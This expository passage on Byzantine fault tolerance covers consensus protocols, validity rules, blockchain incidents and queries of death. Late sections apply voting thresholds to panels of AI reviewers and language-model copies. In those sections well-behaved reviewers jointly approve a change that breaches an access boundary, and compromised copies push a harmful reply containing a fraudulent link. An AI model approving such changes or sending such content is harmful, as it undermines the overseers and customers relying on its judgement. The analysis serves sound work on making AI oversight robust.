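|---|---|---|
| Andrew, 100 copies of the files | 14% more time | 15% more time |
| Andrew, 500 copies of the files | 22% more time | 24% more time |
| PostMark | 47% lower throughput | 13% lower throughput |

The headline range for PBFT, from 2 per cent faster to 24 per cent slower than unreplicated systems, leaves out the largest slowdown, which was in PostMark. The overhead is higher there because the client does less computing of its own between file operations. The 2 per cent gain was over the NFS server in Digital UNIX, which made changes permanent before confirming them, as the standard requires, whereas the Linux server did not. PBFT protects the changes by storing them on several replicas.

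Going from four replicas to seven, which tolerates two faults, made the smaller Andrew test only 3 per cent slower, but a single small operation took up to 30 per cent longer. All these figures come from runs without faults or view changes. In a separate test, a view change took 0.6 milliseconds on average in an idle system and 7 milliseconds when half the operations were writes, although one took 607 milliseconds because a replica had to fetch missing state. The experimenters triggered these changes deliberately, so the times don't include the wait for a timer to expire before replicas replace a bad leader.

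### What the protocol leaves out

Castro and Liskov exclude errors that occur in all replicas at once, but they expect PBFT to mask bugs that appear only under particular timing, since these are less likely to affect every replica together.

Byzantine fault tolerance does not guarantee privacy. A replica needs the data in readable form to compute with it, so one faulty replica can leak everything it holds, and adding replicas gives an attacker more places to steal from. Clients can encrypt data that the service only stores, but encryption wouldn't help if the replicas were copies of a language model assessing a document, because each copy has to read it.

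Malicious clients are a smaller problem than malicious replicas. They cannot make honest replicas disagree, however many of them there are, and the service can refuse operations a client has no right to perform. But a client with permission to write to a shared file can still fill it with garbage.

### Fewer messages and a new leader every round

In PBFT, every replica sends its commit message to every other replica, which takes 12 messages among four replicas and 9,900 among a hundred. Liskov points out that sending the messages through the leader instead would save no bandwidth, because the leader would have to forward copies of everything it received.

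HotStuff, a protocol designed with blockchains in mind, reduces communication by using signatures that the leader can combine into one short certificate. Each replica sends its vote to the leader and gets the certificate back, so the communication in each phase grows only in proportion to the number of replicas. HotStuff uses three voting phases in each view, one more than PBFT. The extra phase lets a new leader continue as soon as it has heard from a quorum, without waiting out the longest possible network delay. *HotStuff-2* keeps these advantages with two phases, and its communication grows with the square of the number of replicas only in the worst case, when one leader after another fails.

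Tendermint, which several blockchains use, changes the leader every round, even when nothing has gone wrong. This removes the need for a separate view-change procedure, as Vander Vos and Cason describe in *Fast Tendermint* (2026). The leader proposes a value, and the replicas vote on it in two stages. A replica that casts a second-stage vote for a value locks that value and rejects any other unless it sees a quorum for that other value from a later round. If no proposal arrives in time, the replicas vote for no value and the next leader takes over.

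### Giving up some tolerance for speed

PBFT and Tendermint need one round of messages for the proposal and two for voting, which is the minimum for a protocol that tolerates any fraction of faulty replicas below one third. On a worldwide blockchain each round takes noticeable time, so designers have looked for ways to vote only once.

Shrestha, Kate and Nayak show in *Hydrangea* what goes wrong if a protocol drops the second vote. Suppose two of seven replicas are malicious, and one of those two is the leader. The leader proposes B to three honest replicas and B′ to the other two. Both malicious replicas vote for B, which gives it five votes, and one honest replica sees all five and finalises B. The next leader cannot wait for more than five reports. These may come from the two honest replicas that voted for B′, one honest replica that voted for B, and the two malicious replicas, which now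 claim they voted for B′. The new leader then sees four votes for B′ and one for B, even though B has already been finalised.

With eleven replicas and two malicious ones, finalising B takes nine votes. Any nine reports then include at least five honest ones for B and at most four for anything else, so the next leader can tell which value to keep. This simple method requires n ≥ 5f + 1, which lowers the tolerated share of malicious replicas from just under a third to just under a fifth. Xiang (2021) describes a protocol that needs only 5f − 1 replicas, so four replicas can tolerate one fault with a single round of voting. The protocol has to identify and exclude lying leaders, and Vander Vos and Cason think this complexity has kept designers from using it.

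Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady (2025), in *Minimmit*, argue that the lower tolerance suits blockchains with thousands of participants, where corrupting a large fraction would be extremely costly. In their simulation of 50 machines across ten regions, Minimmit, which uses one voting round, finalised a block in 220 milliseconds, compared with 299 for a protocol that uses two. Whether this saving of about a quarter justifies the lower tolerance depends on whether corrupting that many participants would be as costly as they claim.

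Other designs count crashes separately, because a crashed replica can't lie about how it voted. Hydrangea can be set to tolerate 10 per cent malicious and 34 per cent crashed replicas together, and it still finalises after one round of voting when at least 83 per cent are working honestly. *Hydrozoan* (2026) requires three more replicas for each malicious replica the system must tolerate, one more for each crashed replica, and two more for each fault it must withstand while still finalising after one round.

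The largest test of this trade-off is on Solana, a blockchain that switched to a new protocol, Alpenglow, on 21 October 2026. Solana's replicas, called validators, have votes weighted by their stake, the money they have committed to the system. According to the Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026), a block becomes final after one round if validators with 80 per cent of the stake vote for it, or after two rounds with 60 per cent in each. The target time to finality is about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds. Two conflicting blocks could both reach 60 per cent only if validators with at least 20 per cent of the stake voted for both.

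The Foundation says Alpenglow tolerates 20 per cent malicious stake plus another 20 per cent offline. Researchers dispute that it can tolerate both at once. Abraham, Nayak and Ranchal-pedrosa (2026), in *Concurrent 2-round and 3-round BFT protocols under granular synchrony*, explain that the combined guarantee depends on an assumption that no leader can equivocate, which means signing two blocks for the same time slot. Chou and colleagues say this assumption doesn't hold under partial synchrony, and Vander Vos and Cason regard the combined guarantee as refuted. The Foundation's own documentation describes leaders equivocating, though so far only by accident, when an operator's main and spare machines were both running. The objections concern the additional offline stake and don't affect the protection against malicious stake below 20 per cent.

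The switch also reduced software variety. Validators had to run programs built on one code base, Agave, because the migration did not support the alternative, Firedancer.

### How Ethereum votes

Ethereum, another large blockchain, keeps the one-third limit. Its validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and the weight of each validator's vote depends on its deposit. To take part, each validator runs a client, which in Ethereum means one of several independently written programs, not a customer sending requests.

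Ethereum divides time into slots, and one validator may propose a block in each slot. An epoch is 32 slots, which is 6.4 minutes with the 12-second slots Ethereum had at launch. The block at the start of each epoch is a checkpoint. Once per epoch, every validator votes for a link to the current checkpoint from an earlier one that already has enough support. If validators with at least two thirds of the stake vote for the same link, the current checkpoint becomes justified. It usually becomes finalised when a link from it justifies the next checkpoint. Justification corresponds roughly to PBFT's prepare phase, and finalisation to its commit phase.

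Any two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake share at least one third of it. Two conflicting checkpoints can therefore both be finalised only if validators with at least a third of the stake break the voting rules, and those validators can lose their deposits. If more than a third of the stake is offline, no checkpoint can get votes from two thirds of the stake, and finalisation stops. PBFT would stop altogether, but Ethereum's validators keep adding blocks that are not yet final. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on faster finality, classes Ethereum's protocol as "ebb-and-flow" for this reason. If finalisation does not resume, the network gradually reduces the deposits of absent validators until the active ones again hold two thirds of the stake.

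The same thresholds apply to client software, because validators running the same client share its bugs. If a client run by validators with more than a third of the stake crashes, finalisation stops. If a client run by validators with at least two thirds of the stake accepts an invalid block, those validators can finalise it without anyone else's votes, even though they are all following the protocol as their client implements it.

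## Agreement is not correctness

Agreement ensures that correct replicas hold the same value, but it places no condition on what that value is. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, describe a setting in which every correct replica proposes a value and later decides one. A protocol has to meet three requirements:

- Termination: every correct replica eventually decides.
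- Agreement: no two correct replicas decide different values.
- Validity: the decision is one that the correct replicas' proposals allow.

As with the generals' two conditions, agreement and validity are each easy to meet alone. Replicas that always decide 0 will agree, but they violate validity if all of them proposed 1. If each replica decides its own proposal, every decision is a proposed value, but two correct replicas may disagree.

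Civit and colleagues define a validity rule as a function that takes which replicas are correct and what each of them proposes, and returns the set of admissible decisions. Researchers use many such rules, and the differences matter most when correct replicas propose slightly different values. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of measuring a room's temperature. Suppose three correct replicas read 20.9, 21.0 and 21.2 degrees, and a faulty fourth reports 85.

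| Rule | Requirement | Decisions it allows here |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If all replicas are correct and propose v, they decide v | Any number |
| Strong validity | If all correct replicas propose v, they decide v | Any number |
| Correct-proposal validity | The decision is some correct replica's proposal | 20.9, 21.0 or 21.2 |
| Range validity | The decision lies between the lowest and highest correct proposals | 20.9 to 21.2 |
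| External validity | The decision passes a check that every replica can run | Any number that passes, for example −40 to 60 |

Weak validity requires nothing if even one replica is faulty. Strong validity works well for yes-or-no questions because if the correct replicas all propose the same answer, they must decide it, and if they are split, either answer was proposed by a correct replica. With more than two options, strong validity requires nothing once the correct replicas' proposals differ, and *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) notes that the correct replicas may then decide a value proposed by a faulty one. Measurements nearly always differ a little, so strong validity permits the correct replicas to decide a faulty replica's reading of 85 degrees.

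Correct-proposal validity would exclude 85, but no protocol can guarantee it when there are many possible values. Suppose every replica proposes a different value and follows the protocol. They have to decide a value that one of them proposed, say replica 3's. Now suppose replica 3 is faulty, but its only misbehaviour is making up its value. The other replicas receive the same messages as before, so they decide the made-up value.

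For numbers, range validity is an achievable substitute. The replicas can agree on the whole list of readings, then discard the f highest and the f lowest. Here that removes 85 and 20.9 and leaves 21.0 and 21.2. A faulty reading survives only if there is a correct reading at least as high and another at least as low, so it can do little harm. Stricter rules require a result close to the median of the correct readings. These methods don't work when the numbers only label candidates in an election, because candidate 2 is not a compromise between candidates 1 and 3. For elections, Constantinescu and colleagues point to rules from voting theory.

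External validity tests the proposed value itself, regardless of who proposed it. Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup introduced it in 2001. It suits blockchains, where every replica can check, for example, whether the owner of the money has signed the transaction that spends it. The definition in *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) requires a single check that all replicas know and can compute efficiently.

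A value that passes the check may still come from a malicious replica, as *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) points out. Some protocols therefore also limit the probability that a malicious replica's proposal wins. *Make Every Word Count* (2022) points out that if everyone knows in advance a value that passes, the replicas can satisfy external validity by always deciding that value. For example, a blockchain that accepted empty blocks could satisfy it without ever processing a payment. Requiring a customer's signature on the decided value prevents this, because the replicas cannot produce such a value by themselves.

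### Which validity rules are achievable

Civit and colleagues proved that, under partial synchrony, weakening the validity rule does not let a system tolerate more faulty replicas. If n ≤ 3f, the only achievable rules are trivial, meaning that some value is admissible whatever the correct replicas propose. Replicas can satisfy such a rule by deciding that value without communicating.

With more than 3f replicas, a rule is achievable exactly when it meets what Civit and colleagues call the similarity condition. A replica may have to decide after hearing from only n − f replicas, some of which may be faulty, while the silent ones may be correct but slow. The condition therefore requires that, for every possible set of n − f proposals, some value is admissible in all the situations that could have produced that set, and that a program can find this value.

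Strong validity requires that if all correct replicas propose the same value, they decide that value. Three replicas, one of them faulty, cannot guarantee this if they must decide without waiting for a silent replica. Suppose replica 1 proposes 0, replica 2 proposes 1 and replica 3 is silent. If replica 2 is faulty and replica 3 is slow but also proposed 0, the decision must be 0. If replica 1 is faulty and replica 3 is slow but proposed 1, the decision must be 1. No decision satisfies strong validity in both cases. With four replicas, a replica can wait for three proposals, say 0, 0 and 1. At least one of the two replicas that proposed 0 is correct, so the correct replicas cannot all have proposed 1, and deciding 0 satisfies strong validity whichever replica is faulty.

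Civit and colleagues showed that the condition is sufficient by constructing a general protocol. The replicas first agree on a list of n − f proposals, and each then applies the same function to the list to find a value that is admissible in every case. The number of messages grows with the square of n. A weaker rule would not reduce the number much, because it grows at least with the square of f under every non-trivial rule. Civit and colleagues' main theory does not cover external validity, but *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* extends the lower bound on messages to it, for any protocol that can reach different decisions when all replicas are correct.

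Constantinescu and colleagues studied protocols that must work whether or not the network delivers messages on time. With signatures and guaranteed delivery deadlines, replicas can achieve weak validity however many of them are faulty. But if a protocol must also work without deadlines, even if only when every replica is correct, then it can tolerate faults in fewer than half the replicas when the deadlines do hold. This limit applies to every non-trivial validity rule, which surprised the researchers because weak validity requires so little.

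### What counts as a bad plan

All of these rules except external validity define a valid decision in terms of what correct replicas proposed. Lamport and colleagues began with a more ambitious goal, which had two requirements: the loyal generals should all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The second requirement is hard to formalise because it needs a definition of a bad plan, and they wrote that "we do not attempt to do so".

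"The Byzantine Generals Problem" proposes that each general report an opinion and that the majority decide. A few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". The standard for a good plan is therefore the loyal generals' own opinions. If fog hides half of the enemy's army from all of them, they will outvote a traitor who favors retreat, attack, and be defeated, even though the procedure worked as intended.

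In a computer system, the corresponding problem is a bad input. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem only ensures that all the processors use the same value. The validity condition IC2 does not help, because it applies only if the device is working. On the Space Shuttle, a procedure for comparing messages could have kept the four computers in agreement but could not have restored the data that the cracked diode had corrupted.

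### Redundant sensors

To guard against bad input, Lamport and colleagues propose measuring important quantities with several devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. If at most one of three altitude sensors is faulty, the median reading always equals one of the good readings or lies between them. With only one sensor, exchanging messages among the computers would not reveal that its reading was wrong.

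The computers still have to agree on what the sensors reported. Suppose that sensors A and B read 1,000 and 1,010 metres, and that faulty sensor C sends 900 to one computer and 1,100 to another. The first computer gets a median of 1,000 from the readings 900, 1,000 and 1,010. The second gets a median of 1,010 from 1,000, 1,010 and 1,100. Both results are reasonable, but if the autopilot is set to level off at 1,005 metres, the first computer commands the aircraft to keep climbing while the second commands it to level off. If the computers first use a solution to the generals problem to settle what each sensor reported, they all calculate the median of the same three numbers.

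Even a working device can give different computers different values. In their 1982 paper, Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock just as it advances, so that one gets the old time and the other the new. If the processors exchange their readings and take medians, the value they settle on lies within the range the clock supplied, which is an early form of range validity.

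Extra sensors help only if most of them are right. If ice blocks all three airspeed probes on an aircraft, the computers may agree on a median that is far from the true speed.

### The Holesky test network

In February 2025, a majority of the validators on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, agreed on an invalid block. Developers use test networks to rehearse upgrades before applying them to the main network. Holesky dated from 2023 and was the largest public test network, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2025). It switched to an upgrade called Pectra on 24 February.

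An Ethereum validator relies on two programs. A consensus client handles the voting, and an execution client processes the transactions in each block and reports whether the block is valid. Pectra made execution clients responsible for tracking the deposits that new validators make when they join. Consensus clients had previously done this, according to EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report*. The deposits go to a contract (a program stored on the blockchain) whose address differs between networks.

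Three of the five main execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky's deposit contract. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) reports that some used the main network's address and others used an address of all zeros. When someone made a deposit shortly after the upgrade, these clients did not detect it and accepted a block that recorded no deposits. The other two, Erigon and Reth, had the correct address and rejected the block. Earlier tests had not caught the error because developers' private networks specified the address explicitly, and copies of the main network used the main network's address.

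The chain split in two, and most of the votes went to the invalid side. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that at 22:44 UTC, 49 minutes after the upgrade, validators with 65 per cent of the eligible stake had voted for the invalid chain, just short of the two thirds needed to justify a checkpoint. ChainSafe, which develops the Lodestar consensus client, ran validators with about 6 per cent of the stake, all using Geth. A separate bug had knocked many of them offline, and the team hurried to bring them back so that the upgraded network could finalise. By the time the team realised that its validators were supporting the invalid chain, that chain's share had reached 71 per cent and it had a justified checkpoint.

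The developers then shut down their validators to keep the invalid chain from being finalised, the opposite of what they would normally do in an outage. The team behind Lighthouse, another consensus client, had already done so when ChainSafe followed at 23:24. The invalid chain never reached finality. ChainSafe thinks its earlier bug may have helped by withholding 5 to 6 per cent of the stake at the critical time.

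Justification alone did a lot of damage. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* explains that a consensus client that is catching up follows the chain with the most votes without first verifying the transactions. Once the client knows of a justified checkpoint, it ignores every block that does not descend from that checkpoint. Lighthouse nodes therefore could not move to the valid chain until the developers added a setting that let operators manually ban the bad block. *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, by the developers of a third consensus client, Nimbus, describes a similar problem. By the time the execution client reported that the block was invalid, Nimbus already treated it as justified. Validators that had voted for the invalid chain also risked penalties if they switched.

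Holesky went two weeks without finality. Developers announced which chain was valid and persuaded operators to join it, and on 10 March enough had joined for the chain to finalise again. Beiko (2025) says in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* that by then so many validators were due to leave the network that processing their exits would take about a year. The developers therefore launched a replacement called Hoodi. Nixo (2025) says in *Checkpoint* that the mistake would not have occurred on the main network, because the developers had written the upgrade with that network's settings in mind.

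Ethereum's guarantee against finalising two conflicting checkpoints held throughout, and it would still have held if the invalid chain had been the only one to finalise. Validity depended on the check in each validator's execution client. External validity assumes that all correct replicas run the same check, but Holesky's validators ran two different ones. The validators with the wrong address were faulty by the protocol's standards, although their operators had done nothing malicious. These validators held more than twice the faulty stake that the protocol can tolerate. The votes did not show that the minority was right, and the developers found that out by tracing the rejected block to the wrong address.

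### Judgements without an exact check

Holesky's developers could settle the matter because the correct address was on record. Many decisions that people might give to AI systems have no such record. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers several AI reviewers that vote on changes to a computer system. One proposed change would let a read-only account write to a live service. Every reviewer receives the same evidence, signs its vote, answers on time and never sends conflicting messages. A quorum still approves the change, which breaches a boundary the system is supposed to maintain.

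He and Yu prove that agreement and termination do not rule this out, even without a malicious reviewer, because a quorum of well-behaved reviewers can make the same mistake. They also prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee a correct result if there is no limit on how the reviewers may err. Correct and mistaken reviewers could produce the same signed votes, and the rule would give the same result in both cases. A guarantee requires something more, such as an exact check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a justified limit on how many reviewers will wrongly approve the same thing.

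### Questions with many acceptable answers

Voting on exact outputs works only if correct replicas produce the same output. Suppose seven copies of a language model each draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The five correct copies write five different letters, all acceptable, and two compromised copies submit the same harmful letter. If a letter needs a majority, none wins and the customer gets no reply. If the letter with the most votes wins, the harmful one is sent with two votes. Strong validity doesn't prevent this because it applies only when all correct copies propose the same letter. With so many possible letters, no protocol can guarantee that the winner comes from a correct copy.

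One remedy is to group answers that amount to the same thing. The copies could vote on whether to offer a refund and how much, ignoring differences in wording. He and Yu require a fixed procedure that always assigns equivalent answers to the same group, and what counts as equivalent depends on the application. The vote covers only the features that the procedure compares, so two letters offering the same refund could be grouped together even if one also contained a link to a fraudulent website.

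Another remedy is to have one participant propose an answer and the others approve it, reject it or abstain. Even when many answers would be acceptable, the reviewers only have to judge whether this one is. Honest reviewers can still fail in two ways, according to He and Yu. Safety suffers if too many approve a bad proposal, and liveness suffers if too many reject a good one or abstain.

Suppose one of ten reviewers is malicious. Suppose also that at most three of the nine honest reviewers will approve any given bad proposal, and at most three will fail to approve any given good one. A bad proposal then gets at most four approvals and a good one at least six, so a threshold of five or six separates them. A threshold of eight would keep out a bad proposal even if six honest reviewers approved it, but the malicious reviewer and two hesitant honest ones could then block a good proposal. If all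 nine honest reviewers mistakenly approve a bad proposal, it can get ten approvals out of ten, and no threshold can stop it.

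## Requests that make every replica fail at once

A single request can crash every healthy replica of a service. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers who run large services, defines a query of death as "an RPC whose contents trigger a failure in the process". An RPC is a request that one program sends to another over a network. Some engineers call a query of death a poison pill.

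Suppose a service splits a bill equally among the people on an account, and a request arrives for an account with nobody on it. Each replica that processes the request divides by zero and crashes. All n replicas fail, but the protocol was built to withstand only f faults. Every replica follows its program exactly, whereas a Byzantine replica may depart from its program in any way. The program and the input together cause the crash, since the program handles other accounts correctly and a program that checked for empty accounts would handle this one too.

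Overload is a different problem, because it depends on how many requests arrive and hardly at all on what any one of them contains. Extra machines relieve an overloaded service, but a query of death will crash the extra machines as well. Limiting how many requests each customer may send doesn't help either, as AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* points out, because one request per machine is enough. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.)

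In a cascading failure, one server crashes, the others take over its work, and the added load crashes them too. Google gives the example of a service that handles 10,000 requests a second but starts to collapse at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will probably not stop the collapse, because by then only a few servers are up at any moment. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover. A query of death can start a cascade if the sender retries it on another machine after each crash.

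### How replication spreads the request

A query of death is a request that crashes any machine that processes it. When a service sends each request to only one machine, a query of death reaches the others only through retries, but state machine replication delivers it to every replica. In PBFT, replicas execute a request only after a quorum has committed to its place in the order, so when the first replica crashes, the others are already bound to execute it too.

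Because the replicas hold the same state, a bug triggered by a rare combination of stored data affects all of them together, and disks of the same size fill up at the same time. Checking each request before assigning it a sequence number doesn't remove the danger, because an earlier request in the queue can still change the state. For example, a request to split a bill among the people on an account may pass the check when the account has two people, but if an earlier request then removes them both, every replica will try to divide the bill by zero.

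Restarting the replicas may not help. A replica typically recovers by loading a saved state and replaying the requests that followed, including the one that crashed it. It can't skip that request on its own, because its state might then differ from the other replicas'.

The blockchain Sui, whose validators run a Byzantine-fault-tolerant protocol, stopped for about two and a half hours on 21 November 2024. Sui (2024) explains that new code for limiting congestion estimated the load from each transaction and deliberately halted the program if the estimate was zero. The programmers had assumed the estimate could never be zero, but it was zero for a transaction that asked for write access to shared data without calling any contract. One such transaction crashed every validator, and they kept crashing after they restarted. The protocol can tolerate faults in just under a third of its validators,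 so it could not keep the network running when all of them failed. The network came back 15 minutes after the developers released corrected code.

### What independence is worth

If each of four replicas has an independent 0.01 chance of failing during some period, the chance that two or more fail is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006.

The three terms are the chances that exactly two, three and four replicas fail. There are six ways to choose two replicas out of four, and four ways to choose three. If all four always fail together, the chance that at least two fail is 0.01, about 17 times as high as when they fail independently. This is why Castro and Liskov see "little benefit" in replication when failures are strongly correlated.

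Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, get the same result for PBFT with four replicas. They also calculate that a crash-tolerant protocol is as reliable on nine cheap machines, each with an 8 per cent chance of failing, as on three machines with a 1 per cent chance. Both work 99.97 per cent of the time, and the nine machines cost about a third as much if each is a tenth of the price. But if the nine machines always failed together, the cheap system would work only 92 per cent of the time. They assume that machines fail independently to simplify the calculation, but acknowledge that real faults cluster around software updates, sudden changes in workload and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

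A shared cause can account for most of the risk even if it causes only a small fraction of each replica's failures. If a tenth of those failures come from a cause that hits all the replicas, each replica's 0.01 chance of failure consists of 0.001 for shared failures and 0.009 for independent ones. With four replicas, the chance of too many failures is about 0.0015, of which the shared cause contributes 0.001. Moving to seven replicas, which tolerate two faults, cuts the independent part from about 0.0005 to 0.000025 but leaves the shared part unchanged. These figures are too optimistic if an attacker knows a query of death, because the attacker can then choose when the replicas fail.

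### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

Both units were still running a routine that aligned their sensors on the launch pad. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but on earlier Ariane rockets it had let the countdown restart quickly after a late interruption. The designers kept it for Ariane 5. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit.

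The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit did the same in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the rocket's main computer had no working unit to switch to. It processed diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the two units. According to the Board, a ground test that fed signals based on the predicted flight to a real unit would have exposed the error.

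Shutting down a computer made sense for a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup could take over. With a design error, it meant switching off "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and a third identical unit would have shut down too. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board suggested that the computers could instead have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

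Placing replicas in different regions doesn't protect them from bad data that they all read. Google Cloud runs a program called Service Control in each region to check whether incoming requests are authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report on how this program failed worldwide.

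On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time. The release revealed no problem because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during that period. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone or some automated process added a policy record with blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code had no error handling for blank fields, so it crashed when it tried to use them. Service Control restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

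Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an off switch, and they finished turning it off everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage had also disabled Google's public status service, so the company's first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

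Google had staged the release of the code but not of the data that activated it. It promised to spread such data gradually in future and to put every change to critical programs behind a switch that is off by default. It also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if one of the checks breaks. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, but if a permission check failed open, an attacker who could crash it could do things it was meant to prevent.

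### Sepolia, March 2025

The Ariane and Google Cloud failures were accidental, but on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, someone found an input that triggered a failure and used it deliberately. The network adopted the Pectra upgrade at 7:29 UTC on 5 March 2025 (Beiko, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*), nine days after the same upgrade had split Holesky.

Marius van der Wijden, a developer of the Geth client, writes in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* that the trouble began with a test deposit that the developers requested shortly after the upgrade. Sepolia's deposit contract accepted deposits only from holders of a special token, so each deposit produced a record of a token transfer as well as the usual deposit record. The upgrade's specification required clients to treat every record from that contract as a deposit and to report an error if it had the wrong format. The transfer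 record had 32 bytes instead of the expected 576, so the clients could not build a block containing the transaction. They produced empty blocks instead, and the transaction stayed in the queue to cause the same error for the next validator.

Several teams wrote these clients independently, but they all implemented the same specification. On Holesky, clients with different settings had disagreed about a block. On Sepolia, the clients agreed, and the network kept finalising blocks while processing almost no transactions.

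The fix was to ignore any record that isn't a deposit. But validators with the fix would accept blocks that the others rejected, so installing it gradually would have split the chain. At about 10:30 the developers agreed that everyone would switch at 14:00. In the meantime, they replaced the test deposits with other transactions that paid higher fees, and blocks were full again.

A few minutes later the blocks were empty again. The developers had given tokens only to people they trusted, but the token's rules let anyone transfer zero tokens, and even that produced a record. Someone using a newly funded account had noticed this and sent a zero-token transfer.

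The developers installed a filter on the machines they controlled, about 10 per cent of the network, to reject transactions that called the deposit contract directly. They kept it secret because they suspected the attacker was reading their chats, and the attacker could have got around the filter by calling the deposit contract through a second contract. The machines with the filter produced full blocks until everyone switched at 14:00. A few blocks later, the attacker's transaction went through harmlessly.

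### Trying a request on one machine first

High Scalability's *Strategy* summarises a lecture by the Google engineer Jeff Dean about a search system that sent each query to thousands of machines in parallel. One bad query could crash them all, and they took a long time to recover. As one defence, Google replayed a month of logged queries to see whether any caused a crash. This works only for queries that resemble earlier ones. Users keep sending new queries, Google keeps changing the software, and an attacker can write a query that nobody has sent before.

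The other defence is a canary request. The system sends each query to one machine and passes it to the rest only if that machine replies. If the machine crashes, the system tries a second one to check whether the query caused the crash. After a set number of crashes, it rejects the query and records it for engineers to examine. A query of death then crashes a few machines instead of thousands, but every harmless query has to wait for the first machine to reply.

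A search system can safely drop a query because queries usually leave the stored data unchanged. A canary, which tests a request on one machine first, is harder to use with state machine replication. The test has to run before the replicas agree on the request's order, and the state may change before they execute it. The test machine may also be malicious. If the service rejected a request after f or fewer replicas reported a crash, malicious replicas could block harmless requests by lying. Waiting for f + 1 reports would ensure that at least one came from an honest replica, but by then f + 1 honest replicas might have crashed. Using a separate test machine would avoid crashing replicas during the test, but the replicas would have to trust that machine.

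Quarantining a request is even harder after the replicas have accepted it. They must all skip it at the same point in the order. Crashed replicas cannot vote to skip it, so operators may have to install new code, as they did on Sui. A filter must also recognise variants of the request. Sepolia's attacker could have evaded the secret filter by calling the contract indirectly.

### Releasing changes in stages

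Besides using canary requests to guard against bad inputs, engineers use staged rollouts to limit the damage from a bad program. They install a new version on a few machines and stop if those machines fail. Google Cloud's outage showed that a staged rollout can miss a fault in code that doesn't run until every machine has it.

Replication can also hide a faulty upgrade during a staged rollout. If the new version crashes one replica out of four, the other three keep the service running and users notice nothing. Engineers who watch only whether the service works may continue the rollout until a second replica fails and the service stops. They need to check that each upgraded replica is processing requests. A staged rollout may be impossible for changes to the rules replicas use to process requests, as it was for the correction on Sepolia.

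### Shuffle sharding

A service with many unrelated customers can limit which machines each customer's requests reach. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with eight servers. If any server may handle any request, one customer's query of death can crash all eight. Suppose the operator instead divides the servers into four fixed pairs, or shards, and assigns each customer to one pair. The query can then crash only two servers, but a quarter of the customers lose service.

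Shuffle sharding assigns each customer one of the 28 possible pairs of servers. A query of death still crashes two servers, but only customers with exactly the same pair lose both of theirs. For a randomly assigned customer, the chance of this is 1 in 28. The chance of sharing just one server with the attacker is 12 in 28, and these customers can keep using their other server if their software retries failed requests there.

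The separation improves quickly as the system grows. Amazon's Route 53, which translates website names into network addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for Amazon to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

The customer whose requests cause the crashes still loses every server in its shard. An attacker with several accounts can crash more of the system, and in the example with eight servers, four accounts are enough to crash all of them if their pairs don't overlap. Sharding limits the damage because most servers never receive a given request, whereas state machine replication requires every replica to process it. An operator can give different customers separate groups of replicas, but a query of death can still stop the whole group that receives it.

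### Wrong answers that look right

A canary request, which is sent to one machine before the others, detects a crash or a missing reply. If the first machine returns a plausible but wrong answer, the system treats the test as passed and sends the request to all the others. Testing the request on a second identical machine would probably produce the same wrong answer, and the agreement would make that answer look more reliable.

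Some copies of Service Control may have made an error of this kind during the Google Cloud outage. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Google, reports that requests to Spotify consistently received "unauthorised" errors. The analysts infer that some copies did not crash but treated the blank fields as meaning the user had no permissions. Google's incident report mentions only crashes. If a program treated blank fields as unlimited permission instead, it would return normal replies, so a canary would not detect the error.

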